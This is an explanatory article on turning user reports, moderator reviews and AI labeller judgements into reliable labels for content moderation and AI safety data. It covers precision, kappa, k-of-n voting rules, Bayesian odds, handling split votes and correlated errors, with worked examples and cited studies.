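# Combining user reports and reviewer judgements into reliable labels for moderation and AI safety data

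## From user reports and reviews to accepted labels

Content moderation means finding posts, images, videos and messages that break an online service's rules, and removing them or limiting who sees them. Services use both software and people to do this, and the people often disagree or make mistakes. A service therefore needs a procedure for combining several fallible opinions about a post into one verdict it can act on. Companies that build AI models need the same kind of procedure, because they train and test their safety systems on prompts and responses that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless.

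An *item* is the thing being judged, such as a post, image, video, prompt or model response. A *labeller* is any person or AI model whose opinion counts toward the verdict, including users, paid moderators and experts. The *accepted label* is the combined verdict, which later steps treat as true. The simplest way to reach one is a *k-of-n rule*, which accepts a label once at least k of n labellers have given it, for instance two out of three. More elaborate methods give more weight to labellers who err less. The choice of method depends on how many wrong labels, how much missed material and how much human work a service will tolerate.

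### The path of one reported post

Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which the UK communications regulator wrote after discussions with six services, describes the usual sequence for moderating a post. Software first compares the post with databases of known violating material. If nothing matches, the post goes live, typically within seconds. If a user then reports it, or a *classifier* (a program trained to recognise likely violations) flags it, the post joins a queue for human review and may stay visible while it waits. Some services prioritise posts in the queue instead of reviewing them in order of arrival. Meta, for example, ranks them by how likely they are to break a rule, how fast they are spreading and how severe the harm would be.

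A moderator then opens the post and judges it against the rules. One review may decide the accepted label, or the service may collect two or three reviews and combine them. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, describe a further step for borderline cases, which the first reviewer passes up to the company's policy team.

The service uses that label to decide whether to remove the post and whether to suspend the author. A mistake here harms one author, or the people who keep seeing one post, and someone has a reason to notice it. Authors can usually appeal.

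Developers can also use the same label to train or test a classifier. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), a survey of the field, calls reviewers' labels crucial to training the models that enforce the rules. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement*, describe a related use at Facebook, where reviewers label a sample of what users see and the company uses those labels to estimate how much violating material is in circulation.

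Errors in training data spread because a classifier applies what it has learned to posts that no reviewer has opened. If moderators wrongly mark a few hundred jokes as threats, the classifier may flag many thousands of similar jokes, and no author can appeal against a training example. The pipeline can also prevent such errors from being corrected. Ofcom notes that moderators commonly see only what users have reported or classifiers have flagged. If a classifier has learned to miss a type of violation and few users report it, moderators will seldom review the posts that could correct the classifier. Errors in test data cause developers to count correct answers as mistakes, and they may then pick the worse of two classifiers.

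### Reports and reviews

A *report* is a user's unprompted complaint that an item breaks a rule. A *review* is a judgement of an item by someone the service has assigned to judge it. Each is one person's opinion of one item, but they are different kinds of evidence, so they shouldn't be counted together as if they were the same.

Users decide for themselves whether to report a post, and a report can only express an objection. Crawford and Gillespie found that a report on the video service Vine was a single click, which users could not explain or undo. Other services had menus of complaints, but none let a user mark a post as troubling but still worth keeping. If a post gets three reports in 10,000 views, the other 9,997 views can't be counted as votes for "harmless", because people who did not report it may have approved of it, been indifferent, or been offended but not bothered to report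 it. Some will not have known how to report it, or will have doubted that reporting would help.

Survey figures suggest how much harmful content goes unreported. In Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026), only 12% of UK children aged 11 to 17 who had recently seen harmful content online used the reporting tool, while 47% ignored the content or scrolled past. Although 87% of the age group had heard of the tool, the most common reason for not reporting was not knowing how.

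Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025), in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, ran five experiments in which Americans read mock comments and flagged any that they found offensive and would normally report. In each study participants flagged only about half of the abusive comments, even though they had just been reminded that they could report them. They were also 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own side, for example of their own political party, than abuse of the other side. The number of reports on a post therefore depends on who saw it as well as on what it contains. Because the experiments used mock comments, they cannot establish how accurate reports are on working platforms.

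Reviewers do not choose which items they review, and they can label an item either harmful or harmless. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams* describes them as people trained on a platform's policies, and Microsoft's *Reviewer training* states that the company periodically checks their decisions. A reviewer's "harmless" label is therefore evidence that an item is harmless, provided that the reviewer looked at it. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022) describes a system in which raters marked violations in videos. A video without marks gave only a weak "harmless" label, because the rater could have skipped a segment that contained a violation. The developers added a reject button so that raters could give an explicit no.

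### The basic measures

Take 10,000 posts, of which 100 truly break a rule, and a reviewer who judges them all.

| | Truly violating | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked violating | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Marked harmless | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all items that truly break the rule: 100 of 10,000, or 1%. *Sensitivity* is the share of violating items that the reviewer marks as violating: 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the reviewer marks as violating: 198 of 9,900, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of items marked as violating that truly are: 80 of 278, or 29%. This reviewer is right about 97.8% of the posts, and yet seven in ten of the posts marked for removal are harmless. Harmless posts outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more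 wrong marks than the violations produce right ones. In general, with prevalence p, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f:

precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Rarer violations make this worse. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) work through the case for Pinterest, which counts prevalence by views instead of posts. If 1,000 of a million views go to violating content, the prevalence is 0.1%. A labeller with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1% finds 900 of them and wrongly marks 999 others, so the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true figure. A service that knows both error rates can correct the measured prevalence by subtracting the false-positive rate, then dividing by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. The correction is only as accurate as the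 two rates, and Dobi and colleagues warn that these can be misstated if the test items are chosen for convenience.

*Coverage* is the share of relevant items that end with an accepted label. Suppose users report 40 of 100 violating posts, reviewers get to 35 of those, and split opinions leave 5 of the 35 undecided. Coverage is then 30%. A service can have excellent precision on those 30 posts while the other 70 have no accepted label.

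All of these measures require someone to know the truth, even coverage, whose total of 100 includes the 60 violating posts that nobody reported. Agreement between two labellers requires no such knowledge, which explains much of its popularity. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two labellers give the same answer, misleads when nearly everything is harmless, because two people who mostly answer "harmless" will mostly match. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

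κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement equals what chance would produce.

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 posts and each marks a different 50 as violating. They agree on the 900 posts that neither marked, so raw agreement is 90%, although they agree on no violations. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. If each had marked half of the posts, with the same 90% raw agreement, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8.

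*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) shows the effect at scale. It compares AI labellers with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments, 7.6% of which the crowd called toxic. Measured against the crowd, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small language model from Anthropic, had a sensitivity of 65% and a false-positive rate of 19%. These rates imply about 80% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.25. A program that labelled every comment harmless would have had 92% raw agreement and a kappa of zero.

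### Why labellers disagree, and what "true" then means

The cause of a low kappa cannot be identified from the score alone. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on 132 publications and ten interviews to separate several causes, each with its own remedy. For moderation, the main ones are slips, unclear rules and real differences of judgement.

A slip is a label that the labeller would take back on a second look, usually the result of fatigue, haste or a misread instruction. In these cases the true label is what the rule plainly requires, and extra reviews help as long as the slips are unrelated. Slips can show up as a pattern in the labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examines labels on political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Labellers confused "negative" with "neutral" at a steady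 rate throughout, which the study attributes to indirect phrasing in the texts. In the later batches, confusion rose across every pair of labels, which suggests that the labellers had stopped paying close attention. Another way to catch slips is to ask the same person to judge the same item again some weeks later. Few papers report doing this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

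Two careful people can read the same unclear rule and apply it differently. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes two annotators who labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 31 posts in a random set. They settled 21 of these by discussion, which also led to clearer guidelines, and a third annotator decided the other 10. Most of the disagreements in the whole dataset concerned rude, intolerant or threatening content. When a rule is unclear, the true label is whatever the people who wrote the rule intend, and there may not be one until they decide. Pinterest takes roughly this view. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) defines the true label as the one given by in-house experts who apply the intent of the written policy. When the policy changes, the experts relabel the same items, so a post's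 true label can change even though nobody has edited the post. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test set for AI moderators, includes the label "underdetermined" for cases in which the written rules do not lead to a single outcome.

People can also understand the rule and the post equally well and still disagree, say on whether a joke is degrading. Collecting more ratings does not remove this disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that people kept disagreeing about whether one sentence follows from another as ratings accumulated, and that noise could not explain all of the disagreement. The true label is then a fact about a group of people, such as the share who would call the joke degrading. Turning that into a yes or no requires deciding whom to ask and where to set the cutoff. Yue gives one precise definition of the label as the majority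 verdict of infinitely many raters, estimated from the few who voted. Other researchers would keep the full distribution of opinion and publish no single label. A platform enforcing a rule cannot do that, since it must either leave a post up or take it down.

Workers can lose pay when managers mistake the cause of disagreement. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which annotation managers blamed widespread disagreement on carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although the instructions or the data were more likely at fault.

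High agreement can also mislead. When Pinterest's labellers agree with one another but not with the experts, Tian and colleagues infer that the labellers share a misunderstanding of the policy. Yue found a bias that overall agreement conceals. Haiku wrongly flagged 12% of harmless comments that didn't contain "you", but 51% of those that used it four or more times. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so this bias makes conversations appear to grow more toxic as they go on. In one comparison, Yue had each model flag as many comments as the crowd had. Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Gemma, an open Google model, did (kappa of 0.31 against 0.26), but toxicity rose with reply depth in Haiku's labels and fell in both Gemma's and the crowd's. The crowd's labels are also imperfect, because most comments had four raters and a two-two tie counted as toxic.

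### Error, coverage and cost

A service has to trade off label error, coverage, and the money, time and strain that labelling takes. Label error is the share of accepted labels that are wrong, under whichever meaning of "true" the service has chosen. Coverage is the share of relevant items that get an accepted label.

Tian and colleagues measured one such trade-off on adult content labelled by Pinterest's experts. A majority of three ordinary reviewers beat a single reviewer by 4 percentage points on sensitivity and 2.5 on precision, but required three times as many reviews. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 22.5 points more sensitive than the single reviewer, but its false-positive rate was 47.7 points higher. About half the test items were violations. On a live platform, where violations are rare, a false-positive rate that high would produce far more false positives than true ones. Pinterest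 nonetheless replaced its three-person majorities with language models for measuring prevalence, with continuous checks against expert labels. This cut the cost more than thirtyfold.

The effect of reviewing on reviewers' well-being is harder to measure than its financial cost. Reviewers spend their days on material that other people reported because it was disturbing, and each additional review that a rule requires exposes one more person to it. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* treats reviewers' well-being as a critical concern and lists counsellors, group therapy and the screening of applicants among the measures that employers take. Volunteer moderators are unpaid and, according to TSPA, often lack such support.

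## The arithmetic of k-of-n agreement rules

A service that knows its reviewers' error rates can work out those of a k-of-n rule. Here k counts "violating" votes, and an item with fewer than k of them gets the label "harmless". If each of the n reviewers votes "violating" with probability q, the chance that at least k of them do so is

P = Σ C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

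where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of n. For a violating item, q is one reviewer's sensitivity and P is the sensitivity of the rule. For a harmless item, q is one reviewer's false-positive rate and P is the false-positive rate of the rule. The formula assumes *conditional independence*: once the true label is fixed, one reviewer's error says nothing about another's. Reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes gain less from voting than the formula predicts.

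In this example, each reviewer has a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a violating item gets exactly two "violating" votes with probability 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.325, and three with probability 0.85³ = 0.614. The rule's sensitivity is the sum, 94%. The same calculation with 5% in place of 85% gives a false-positive rate of 0.7%. The table applies the formula to five rules and counts the wrong labels in 100,000 items, of which 2,000 violate.

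| Rule | Sensitivity | Precision | Violations missed | Harmless items accepted as violating | Average reviews per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 85% | 26% | 300 | 4,900 | 1.00 |
| 2-of-2 | 72% | 86% | 555 | 245 | 1.07 |
| 2-of-3 | 94% | 73% | 122 | 711 | 2.10 |
| 3-of-3 | 61% | 99% | 772 | 12 | 1.08 |
| 3-of-5 | 97% | 94% | 53 | 113 | 3.16 |

Raising k while n stays the same trades false positives for missed violations. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 removes nearly all the false positives but misses six times as many violations. The 2-of-2, 2-of-3 and 3-of-3 rules each produce about 800 wrong labels, so a service comparing them on overall accuracy would see almost no difference. Adding reviewers can reduce both kinds of error, as 3-of-5 does, but 3-of-5 takes three times the work of a single review.

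### Stopping once the outcome is fixed

The last column assumes that reviewers judge an item one after another, and that the service stops once the remaining votes cannot change the outcome. Under 2-of-2, a first vote of "harmless" decides the label, so only items whose first vote is "violating" need a second review. These are 85% of the violating items and 5% of the harmless ones, or 6.6% of the total, so the average is 1.07 reviews per item. A 2-of-3 rule needs at least two reviews for every item, plus a third for the 10% on which the first two reviewers disagree.

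Unanimity takes few reviews here because violations are rare and one "harmless" vote settles most items. If half the items violated, as might happen in a queue of user reports, 3-of-3 would take 1.81 reviews per item instead of 1.08. Unanimity also misses 39% of violating items, because a mistaken "harmless" vote from any one of the three reviewers ends the process.

*CrowdScreen* (Parameswaran, Garcia-Molina and colleagues) shows that this kind of early stopping does not reduce accuracy. The paper plots each procedure on a grid, with "no" votes along one axis and "yes" votes along the other, and marks the points where the procedure stops and decides. One example always asks four people and accepts an item with two or more "yes" votes. After two "yes" or three "no" votes, the remaining answers cannot change the decision, so the procedure can skip those questions. A service that needs quick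 decisions can still ask several people at once and cancel the outstanding requests when it has enough answers.

A service can save more reviews by stopping before the outcome is certain. Parameswaran and colleagues found that when few items are positive, the best procedures use their extra questions to confirm a "yes". In the running example, such a rule might accept "harmless" if the first vote is "harmless", and otherwise continue until either label has three votes. This rule has a sensitivity of 84% and a precision of 96%. It takes an average of 1.19 reviews per item, and cuts false positives from 4,900 with a single reviewer to 69. However, it can't catch more than the 85% of harmful items that the first reviewer catches, because items that reviewer misses are not reviewed again.

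Flexible stopping points also help when positives are common. In one calculation by Parameswaran and colleagues, 60% of items were positive and the overall error had to stay below 5%. The best flexible rule they found needed about 3.9 questions per item, compared with about 5.6 for the best rule that stopped at a fixed number of "yes" or "no" votes. These figures come from assumed error rates and independent votes, so they measure the savings under ideal conditions.

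### How likely a violation is after a given vote

Precision is an average over everything that a rule accepts. For a single item with a known vote count, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the item violates. The calculation is easiest in odds, where a probability P corresponds to odds of P / (1 − P). With prevalence p, sensitivity s, false-positive rate f, v votes for "violating" and h votes for "harmless":

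odds of a violation = p / (1 − p) × (s / f)^v × ((1 − s) / (1 − f))^h

In the running example the odds start at 1 to 49. Each "violating" vote multiplies them by 17, and each "harmless" vote divides them by 6.3. The resulting probabilities are:

| | No "harmless" votes | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "violating" vote | 26% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Two | 86% | 48% | 13% |
| Three | 99% | 94% | 71% |

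An item with a 2–1 vote for "violating" is slightly more likely to be harmless than violating, even though two of three careful reviewers judged it violating. Under a 2-of-3 rule with early stopping, about a third of the items accepted as violating have a 2–1 vote. The rest have a 2–0 vote and are 86% likely to violate. The rule's 73% precision is an average across both groups, and a service that keeps only the final label can't tell which group an item belongs to.

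Parameswaran and colleagues prove that the probability depends only on the vote counts, not on the order of the votes or the stopping rule. A service that records every vote can therefore change its rule later and reuse the old reviews.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested Bayes' rule against majority voting with real raters. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether images contained a given concept, such as a lizard, so that the researchers could check explanations of what single neurons in image models respond to. The workers were wrong 13% of the time. At that error rate, if 1% of images contain the concept, an image that gets two "yes" votes out of two has only a 31% chance of containing it.

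Bayes' rule with a flat 1% starting probability did little better than majority voting in their tests. The large gain came from giving each image its own starting probability, which they took from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. This method reached similar accuracy for about a fifth of the cost, and one rater per image was enough for most budgets. They measured accuracy by the error in a correlation estimated across many images, so the result does not show how often individual labels were right. A moderation service could use a classifier's score in the same way, provided the score is a realistic probability and reviewers do not see it before they vote.

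### Choosing k from the costs of the two errors

Whether 48% is enough to remove a post depends on what each mistake costs. Let A be the cost of accepting "violating" for a harmless item, and B the cost of missing a violation. For an item that violates with probability P, accepting "violating" has an expected cost of (1 − P)A, and accepting "harmless" has an expected cost of PB. "Violating" is the cheaper label when

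P > A / (A + B)

If a wrongful removal and a miss are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. It is 80% if a wrongful removal is four times as harmful as a miss, and 10% if a miss is nine times as harmful as a wrongful removal.

Substituting the odds formula, with k "violating" votes and n − k "harmless" ones, gives the best k for a fixed number of reviewers. It is the smallest whole number that is at least

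[ln(A(1 − p) / (Bp)) + n × ln((1 − f) / (1 − s))] / ln(s(1 − f) / (f(1 − s)))

For three reviewers, if a miss and a wrongful removal are equally bad, the expression is 2.02, so 3-of-3 is narrowly the best rule. If a miss is twice as bad as a wrongful removal, the expression falls to 1.87 and 2-of-3 is best. The 2-of-3 rule stays best until a miss is about 116 times as bad, when a single "violating" vote should be enough. For five reviewers, if the two errors are equally bad, the best rule is 3-of-5.

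If a miss and a wrongful removal are equally bad, the expression is 1.23 with one reviewer, so a single vote is never enough to label an item harmful. Acting on single votes produces 5,200 wrong labels in 100,000 items, whereas labelling everything harmless produces 2,000. A service with these error rates that removes posts on one reviewer's word treats a miss as at least 2.9 times as bad as a wrongful removal, whether or not anyone there chose that ratio deliberately.

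Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, derived the best quorum from the group's size, its members' ability and the initial bias towards one of the options. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested a threshold of this kind on 28 language models. The models judged items with known answers in four tasks, which included checking computer code and solutions to maths problems. Li and Hai chose k for each committee using the relative seriousness of each kind of error and the models' error rates, which they estimated on half of the items. On the other half, the total error, weighted by seriousness, was 13% lower with the chosen thresholds than with majority voting, even though the calculation wrongly treated the models' errors as independent. Good and bad items were about equally common in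 these tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how large the gain would be when violations are rare.

A badly chosen k can also give reviewers a reason to vote against their own judgement. Suppose a service uses 3-of-3 although a miss is twice as bad as a wrongful removal. A reviewer's vote changes the outcome only if the other two have voted "violating". In that case, an item the reviewer thinks harmless still has a 48% chance of violating. Removal is the better choice above 33%, so the reviewer should vote "violating". Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, prove more generally that under a k-of-n rule, honest voting is rational for everyone only if no other k would do better. Their proof assumes that reviewers agree on how bad each error is and reason about each other's votes, which is a lot to expect of moderators working through a queue.

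### What to do with split votes

Services that want unanimous labels must decide what to do when reviewers disagree. In the running example, three reviewers split on 14.7% of items, and only about 5% of those items violate. The table compares four ways to handle these splits. In all four, an item is labelled immediately if all three reviewers agree. The adjudicator is an expert with an illustrative sensitivity of 95% and false-positive rate of 1%.

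| Treatment of split items | Sensitivity | Precision | Items with an accepted label | Average reviews per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 61% | 99% | 85% | 2.90 |
| Ask an adjudicator | 98% | 93% | 100% | 3.05 |
| Continue until either label has three votes | 97% | 94% | 100% | 3.16 |
| Continue until "violating" has three votes | 99.7% | 12% | 100% | 8.46 |

The last treatment requires three votes to accept an item as violating, but it never lets a split item end as "harmless". Reviewers mark a harmless item as violating once in every 20 reviews on average, so a harmless item that keeps going back will eventually collect three such votes. Precision falls to 12%, less than half that of a single reviewer, and harmless items take up most of the extra work. Li and Hai prove more generally that if k stays fixed while the number of votes grows without limit, the rule ends up accepting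 everything. A platform that removed posts after a fixed number of user reports would have the same problem, because a popular post keeps gaining viewers who might report it by mistake.

Discarding split items leaves very accurate labels, but it removes 38% of the violations and only 14% of the harmless items. Prevalence estimated from the remaining items would be 1.45% instead of 2%. Real reviewers also split more often on difficult items, so the remaining items would include few hard cases for training or testing a classifier.

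Adjudication helps only if the adjudicator is better than the first reviewers. An adjudicator who has the same error rates as the others and votes without knowing how they split gives exactly the sensitivity and false-positive rate of a 2-of-3 majority, while using an extra review. With the expert in the table, adjudication does about as well as the 3-of-5 rule with early stopping, which collects votes until either label has three. This rule suits a service with many ordinary reviewers and few experts.

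An even number of votes can produce a tie. Yue's study of news comments treated a 2–2 split in crowd votes as toxic, but in the running example a 2–2 tie leaves only a 13% chance of a violation. Ties with more votes show the limits of the model. The formula gives an item with ten votes each way a 99.7% chance of being a violation, because ten independent false positives in 20 reviews would be very unlikely. It would be more sensible for a moderator to conclude that the item is ambiguous and that more votes will not settle it. Parameswaran and colleagues suggest stopping in such cases to save money, if the service can tolerate a few doubtful decisions. When mistakes would be disastrous, as in screening for disease, they prefer to limit the error of every decision.

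### Condorcet's theorem and the best weights

The reason to expect more votes to help goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it with two conditions. Voters must be right or wrong independently, and each must have the same probability of being right, above one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. It approaches 1 because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a large group settles near each voter's probability of being right, which is more than half.

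For moderation, the conditions have to hold separately for violating and harmless items. The running example meets them, with 85% of votes correct on violating items and 95% on harmless ones. If reviewers caught only 40% of some kind of violation, such as insults in coded language, a majority would do worse than one person, with a sensitivity of 35% with three reviewers and 21% with fifteen. Reviewers would still mark these violations far more often than harmless items, so a 4-of-15 rule would catch 91% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. In large groups, a threshold works whenever k/n lies between an individual reviewer's false-positive rate and sensitivity. Majority voting is the special case where k/n is about one half.

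Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, give conditions under which the error shrinks exponentially as labellers are added, even if some are hostile. Suppose competent labellers are at least 85% accurate and the rest always vote for the wrong label. Majority voting still succeeds in a large enough crowd when more than 59% of labellers are competent.

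Independence is the harder condition to meet. Reviewers see the same post, often with the same missing context, which can mislead them all at once. Considering only items with the same misleading feature can restore independence in theory, but most reviewers may then be wrong about those items, which breaks the other condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that larger groups can plausibly be more reliable, but that it is untenable to claim they approach infallibility as they grow. Pinterest's three-person majorities were only 4 percentage points more sensitive than a single reviewer, compared with 9 in the running example. Shared mistakes would produce such a shortfall, although Pinterest's reviewers may also have had different error rates.

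When labellers differ in skill, counting their votes equally wastes information. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* (Shapley and Grofman) give the best weights for independent voters when both answers are equally likely beforehand and both errors are equally bad. A voter who is right with probability a should have a weight proportional to ln(a / (1 − a)). Someone who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94 and someone who is right 80% of the time gets 1.39, so one 95% voter should narrowly outvote two 80% voters.

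Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations*, extended the result to unequal costs, any prevalence, and voters whose sensitivity and false-positive rate differ. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give a short proof. In the notation used above, each labeller's weight is

w = ln(s(1 − f) / (f(1 − s)))

and the rule accepts "violating" when the weights of those who voted for it add up to at least

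ln(A(1 − p) / (Bp)) + Σ ln((1 − f) / (1 − s))

where the sum runs over all the labellers. If they all have the same error rates, their weights are equal and the rule reduces to the best k-of-n rule. Someone who marks harmless items as often as violating ones gets a weight of zero. The reviewers in the running example each have a weight of 4.7. A cautious reviewer who catches only 60% of violations, but wrongly marks just 1% of harmless items, has a slightly higher weight of 5.0. To use such weights, a service needs both error rates for every labeller, and it cannot measure them directly without items whose true labels it already knows.

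## What happens when labellers make the same mistakes

If three reviewers each wrongly mark 5% of harmless items, and their errors are unrelated, all three will wrongly mark the same item for about one in every 8,000 harmless items. Real errors coincide more often than that, so a second or third vote gives less protection than it would if errors were unrelated.

### Why errors coincide

Some items mislead almost everyone. Most moderators who read a threat quoted from a film, with no sign that it is a quotation, will probably mark it as a threat. Moderators who learned a rule from the same unclear guide may all misapply it, as Pinterest's labellers seem to have done when they agreed with one another but not with the company's experts. In the experiments by Enock and colleagues, people were also less likely to flag abuse of the other political side, so a panel drawn from one side would tend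 to miss the same comments.

Reviewers who can see earlier votes may copy them, sometimes for good reasons. In the running example, a reviewer who thinks an item harmless, but sees that two colleagues have independently marked it as violating, should put the chance of a violation at 48%. If a miss is even slightly worse than a wrongful removal, the sensible vote is "violating". The fourth reviewer can work out that the third would have voted that way whatever they thought of the item, so the fourth and all later reviewers face the same choice. The item collects many "violating" votes that together hold no more information than the first two. Economists call this an informational cascade. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews the research on cascades and adds a mathematical model of voters who copy or oppose one another. In the model, this influence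 can make the majority less accurate.

Coordination has a similar effect. If one person persuades fifty others to report a post, the service receives fifty reports but only one opinion.

AI labellers can make the same errors without any contact, because developers train them on much the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Better models will therefore not necessarily be more independent labellers.

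*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests similar training data, fine-tuning and architecture as causes. Surprising outcomes probably account for part of the correlation, since they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### An example with misleading items

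Suppose that, in the running example, 4% of harmless items look bad enough that each reviewer marks them as violating with probability 0.8, and that each reviewer marks the rest as violating with probability 0.01875. The average false-positive rate is still 5%, because 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.01875 = 0.05. Votes on violating items stay independent, so the sensitivity of each rule does not change.

The false-positive rate of a 3-of-3 rule is now

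0.04 × 0.8³ + 0.96 × 0.01875³ = 0.0205

or about 2%, compared with 0.0125% when errors are unrelated. The table shows the effect on 100,000 items, of which 2,000 violate.

| Rule | Harmless items accepted as violating: unrelated errors | With misleading items | Precision: unrelated errors | With misleading items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 4,900 | 4,900 | 26% | 26% |
| 2-of-3 | 711 | 3,610 | 73% | 34% |
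| 3-of-3 | 12 | 2,008 | 99% | 38% |
| 3-of-5 | 113 | 3,699 | 94% | 34% |

A service that tested its reviewers one at a time would not notice the problem, because each reviewer's error rates are the same in both cases. Hiring more reviewers would not help, because as the panel grows, a majority rule accepts nearly all of the 3,920 misleading items and precision stays near 34%. Requiring a unanimous vote from five reviewers raises precision only to 41% and misses 56% of violations.

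Shared errors on violating items have a more mixed effect. If every reviewer missed the same 15% of violations and caught all the others, every k-of-n rule would have a sensitivity of 85%. That is lower than the 94% that 2-of-3 achieves with independent votes, but higher than the 61% that 3-of-3 achieves. A rule that requires unanimity misses fewer violations when reviewers tend to catch the same ones.

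### The effective number of votes

A common way to summarise dependence is to ask how many independent votes would be worth as much as the votes a service actually has. If the average correlation between two labellers' errors is ρ, the *effective number of votes* is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0 means that errors are unrelated, and 1 means that labellers always err together. With ρ = 0.3, three votes are worth 1.9 independent votes, and no number of votes is worth more than 1/0.3, or 3.3. The formula comes from the variance of an average: the average of n correlated votes has the same variance as the average of this smaller number of independent votes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar conclusion about experts' numerical estimates and found that the upper limits tend to be remarkably low.

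Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that each had 100 human labels. Kohli treated the majority human label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The models' majority vote was right on 72% of items, whereas independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model did as well as the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

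*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an even stronger correlation, 0.96, among three AI models that predicted stock movements. Their three votes were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model. If the models had been independent, it would have been right 64.9% of the time.

The formula is an approximation because it treats every pair of labellers as equally correlated. It also describes the spread of an average, whereas the accuracy of a k-of-n rule depends on how often k labellers err at once. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, shows that individual accuracy and pairwise correlation do not determine how often a majority is right. In the example with misleading items, the correlation on harmless items is 0.49, so three votes have an effective number of 1.5. With the same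 correlation and the same 5% false-positive rate, the precision of the 3-of-3 rule could be anywhere from 33% to 87%, depending on the pattern of errors. A low effective number is therefore a useful warning, but a service cannot calculate its error rates from it.

### Shared influence in large groups

Long before AI labellers, voting theorists asked whether Condorcet's theorem still holds when voters influence one another. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) gave two models of dependence in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*. In the best known, which Karge (2026) sets out in *Bridging Dependence*, each voter adopts an opinion leader's view with probability π and otherwise relies on private judgement. If the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between two votes is π².

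Suppose reviewers with a sensitivity of 85% half the time copy an equally good senior colleague, who does not vote. The correlation between any two reviewers' votes on violations is then 0.25. A majority of three reviewers catches 89% of violations, instead of the 94% it would catch if they judged independently. A majority of five catches 90%, and a majority of 101 only 86%. When the senior colleague misses a violation, each reviewer has a 42.5% chance of marking it, so a large group will almost always vote "harmless".

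Ladha (1992) proved a guarantee that covers other kinds of dependence and needs only the average correlation. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state it for voters who are right with average probability p. If the number of correct votes has variance σ², the majority is right with probability at least

d² / (σ² + d²), where d = n(p − 1/2)

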